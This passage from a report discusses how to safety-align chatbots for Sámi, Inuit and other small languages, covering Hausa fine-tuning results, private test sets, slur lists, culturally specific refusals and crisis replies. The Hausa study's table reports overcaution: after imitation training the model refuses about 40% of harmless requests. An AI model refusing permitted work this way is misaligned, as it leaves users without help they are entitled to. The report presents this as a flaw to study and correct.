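*LSR* cites an earlier study in which safety training with human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages and 20 percent in low-resource ones. Speakers could narrow the difference by writing refusals to harmful requests in their own language, along with helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested this in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, and people corrected 3,000 of them. The correctors fixed the grammar, adjusted the level of formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. They also had to make some of the harmful answers more harmful, because machine translation had softened them.

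Lemofouet and colleagues' examples left out some kinds of harm in the English dataset, including animal abuse and privacy violations, because they considered them not relevant to Hausa speakers. A Sámi institution would probably want to include these two, because herders may ask about slaughter and private information spreads quickly in a small population.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on the examples in two stages. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then compared better answers with worse ones, a step called preference training. They then tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with Google's Gemini as the judge. In the table, helpfulness and language quality are scores from 0 to 100.

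| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| 3,000 corrected and 7,000 uncorrected | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| 3,000 corrected, then preference training | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| All 10,000, then preference training | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Imitation training made the model's refusals much more fluent, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Preference training corrected most of these unnecessary refusals but ruined the model's Hausa. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at the same time.

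The study can't show that any of the training made the model safer. Every version, including the untrained one, got a perfect refusal rate because the judge could only label an answer safe or unsafe and counted harmless nonsense as safe. The study also can't show whether correcting the translations was worth the effort. The larger set had more than three times as many examples, so its advantage may come from size alone. To find out, the researchers would have to compare 3,000 corrected examples with the same 3,000 uncorrected ones.

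The formula for preference training suggests why the language got worse:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

The model now gives the better answer probability p₁ and the worse one p₂. Before this stage, those probabilities were q₁ and q₂. β is a fixed setting, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, but the formula doesn't directly reward good Hausa. Suppose the better answer becomes half as probable as before and the worse one a tenth as probable. The bracket is then log 0.5 − log 0.1, which is positive, so the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to write the better answer.

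Speakers who rate Sámi answers should therefore compare language and safety separately. A model can learn grammar from two refusals when only one is grammatical, and learn to refuse from two fluent answers when only one gives dangerous help. An average grade is less useful because it can hide a serious error. Russell's *Found in translation* describes how "condo" became the Inuktitut word for "condom" in Microsoft translations that the Nunavut government had hired Jeela Palluq-Cloutier to rate from 0 to 100. If that sentence scored 0 and nine others scored 100, the average would still be 90, so raters should also record serious errors.

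Other methods need fewer examples. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study that improved refusals with as few as 1,000 examples by having the model write a short reason first. Another study transferred English safety behavior to Swahili and Yoruba without any example answers in those languages. This method would suit Skolt Sámi if a model understood the language well enough. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes CultureGuard, in which language models write local examples, a classifier filters them and native speakers check the result. This saves time only if the models' drafts are good enough to correct.

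Model size also matters. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse in 12 European languages. Large models kept strong safety behavior with little loss of ability, while small models struggled, especially with low-resource languages. All the examples were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about refusals written by speakers. They do suggest that a Sámi school that needs a small model on its own server will find it harder to make that model safe than a company with a large model would.

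### Written norms and slur lists

A community could also write down how a chatbot should behave. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that Māori tribal leaders in New Zealand have published AI safeguards for data and traditional knowledge. These safeguards are meant for the agencies that use the data, so a statement used to train a chatbot would also have to describe how the chatbot should answer.

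Each rule has to be concrete enough for a grader to test. "Ask which area the user means before describing a pattern" is much easier to test than "respect Sámi handicraft." Speakers could turn each rule into a few example answers, or a model judge could compare answers with the rule. The judge could start with Norwegian answers, where it makes fewer language errors, but someone would still have to check that the model being tested behaves the same way in Sámi.

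Slur lists should contain more than the words themselves. For each term, speakers could record who it targets, how serious it is and a sentence in which it is harmless. The grammar tools from Tromsø could then produce the inflected forms. Publishing the list would help developers build filters, but it would also show abusers which spellings to avoid. Abusers already know the common slurs, so those could be public while rarer spellings stay private.

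### Private test questions

GiellaLT already keeps test texts apart from its ordinary collection. Developers use the ordinary texts to find words missing from their dictionaries and add them, so a spellchecker would do unrealistically well on those texts. They can later move a test text into the ordinary collection, but not the reverse. A chatbot would likewise do unrealistically well on test questions it had been trained on.

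Zamir and colleagues openly released human translations of a general knowledge test into Inuktitut, Chichewa and Māori. Anyone can now compare models in Inuktitut, which is valuable because the language has hardly any tests. But crawlers can collect the questions for training data, so high scores will become less convincing over time.

A Sámi institution that wants a private test first needs to own it or have the right to control it. Copyright normally belongs to the people who write the questions, so the institution needs a written agreement with them. The agreement should cover payment, credit and what happens if a writer wants to withdraw. But copyright doesn't protect the idea behind a question, so a developer who sees the test could legally train on reworded versions.

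Testing a commercial chatbot also reveals the questions to the company, which may store them. The institution could require the company to promise not to keep the questions or train on them, and it could run open models on its own computers. To check for leaks, it could write new questions of similar difficulty. If a model gets 80 of 100 old questions right but only 55 of 100 new ones, it has probably seen the old ones.

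Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to trust the results. A developer with a bad score may suspect that the questions are wrong, and a friendly institution could choose questions that flatter its partner. Several measures would help:

- Before the test, the institution publishes a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This proves that nobody changed the questions afterwards, though not that they were fair.
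- An outside reviewer who speaks the language checks the questions and a sample of the grades under a confidentiality agreement.
- Each year, the institution publishes 20 of 100 questions and replaces them. At the 24 minutes per factual question estimated for a first Northern Sámi test, that takes eight hours of work.

### Three cases of culturally specific alignment

Culturally specific alignment means training a model to follow a community's own norms where general safety training conflicts with them or doesn't cover the issue. Sámi AI Lab wants everything it develops to follow Sámi ethical norms. Nobody appears to have measured whether a small dataset can align a model this way in a Sámi or Inuit language, so the behavior described below is a proposal.

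#### Restricted knowledge

Suppose a family knows the location of an old Sámi offering site and doesn't share it with outsiders. A chatbot that is asked for the location should decline and explain that some sites are not public. It should still answer questions about what offering sites are and how people used them. A test would need both kinds of question, since a model that refused to discuss Sámi religion at all would protect the location but couldn't help a Sámi pupil learn about the religion.

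The training examples should use invented sites, because real ones would teach the model the locations it is supposed to withhold. Withholding a location is harder to justify when it is in a well-known book. A refusal then protects the site only from people who won't look it up, although that may still reduce the number of visitors.

#### Gákti and duodji designs

The *gákti*, the traditional Sámi dress, varies by area, and its details can show where the wearer's family comes from. Sámi AI Lab has fine-tuned an image model on the gákti from Ullsfjord in northern Norway. In the published pictures, the training increasingly influences the results, but the lab gives no measure of their accuracy. The lab also works on *duodji*, Sámi handicraft, and has held workshops for students of the craft.

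Evaluators could test accuracy by asking people from Ullsfjord whether an image shows their gákti or a mixture from several places. A good model would also ask which area the user means and say when it doesn't know the pattern.

A model can't verify who has permission to use a design. A Sámi student learning to sew and a company making cheap costumes might ask for the same one. A rule that only Sámi people may get help would mostly reward lying. A more practical rule would have the model explain the norms to everyone and decline only when a user openly asks for a copy to sell as authentic. Better training also makes copying easier, so the community has to decide whether accurate pictures are worth that risk.

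#### Crisis support in Greenland and Nunavut

Greenland and Nunavut have very high suicide rates, and there appears to be no published test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis there. A chatbot trained mostly on American text may recommend a crisis line that doesn't work in Nuuk or has no Greenlandic speakers. In a small settlement, the nearest hospital may be a flight away, and the person on duty at the local health centre may be a relative, so the user may need another option.

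A suitable reply would be in the user's language, ask whether the person is in immediate danger and give a local number that works. It would also offer a second contact and leave out information about methods of self-harm. Clinicians and speakers of the language should write these replies together. The phone numbers should come from a list that the health service keeps up to date, because a number the model learned in training may be years old. In these replies, local norms should add to the general safety rules and never replace them.

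### Speakers' time and privacy

Writing 3,000 safety examples at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, about three times as long as the first Northern Sámi test outlined earlier. Even 1,000 would take 167 hours. That may be possible in Greenlandic, but in the smallest Sámi languages the people who would write the examples also teach, translate and work on dictionaries.

Trosterud and colleagues see an ethical choice in how fluent speakers, who are often elderly, spend their remaining working hours. They consider it bad practice to use this time on closed commercial products or on a platform that will soon be outdated. They prefer work that several groups can reuse, such as recorded stories that document both the language and traditional life. By that standard, writing safety examples that only one company's chatbot uses would be a poor use of a speaker's time. A small set of test questions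 and checked emergency answers would be easier to justify.

The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia (FPCC, 2026) warns that exaggerated promises about AI draw money and attention away from the community work that keeps languages in use. Several groups, including Heritage Lab and Microsoft, are building Inuktitut tools separately, and the Iqaluit researcher Robin Anawak told Baker about his own translation tool for learners. If they all keep their data closed, they may ask the same speakers to repeat the same work. Sharing would save effort, but *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) points out that fair agreements take time and trust to establish.

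Removing names doesn't protect people in a small community. According to the ethical guidelines at taiuru.maori.nz, small and thinly spread populations face a higher risk of being identified from anonymised data. Of 300 Skolt Sámi speakers, perhaps one in 20 is in a given age group and one in ten has a given occupation. If age and occupation are unrelated, only one or two people match both. A dataset of crisis conversations should therefore use invented cases, and published results shouldn't reveal the age or home village of individual graders.

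### Disagreement and adoption

Indigenous people disagree about whether to share all their language data, some of it or none, as Trosterud and colleagues acknowledge. They also disagree about whether AI will destroy their languages, rescue them or make no difference. The researchers want to explain the consequences and leave the decision to the community. Their example is a South Sámi nursery deciding whether to admit children who speak Lule or Northern Sámi. It should admit them if its purpose is to give all the children a place to meet, but not if its purpose is to revive South Sámi.

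The same approach would work for a dataset. An institution that wants as many good tools as possible should open more of its text, while one that mainly wants bargaining power should keep more of it closed. It can apply different policies to different texts, because contributors can select different access levels. When norms are disputed, the dataset can include both views, and the chatbot can explain that people disagree.

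Developers may still ignore the dataset. The organisers of a Nordic conference in November 2026 note in Kielipankki's *Språkteknologi och AI i Norden 2026* that minority languages usually offer no strong commercial incentive. A company may also decide that a thousand Sámi examples aren't worth the work of reading an unfamiliar licence. Public funding has filled this gap before. Moshagen's *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages* traces two decades of Sámi tools to money the Norwegian government gave the Sámi Parliament in 2004.

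*NorwAI's Large Language Models* shows that some developers seek out Sámi text. Buyers may have more influence than donors over developers that don't. If Greenland's government or a Norwegian school authority required a result on the community's test before buying a chatbot, developers would have a reason to ask for the training examples too.
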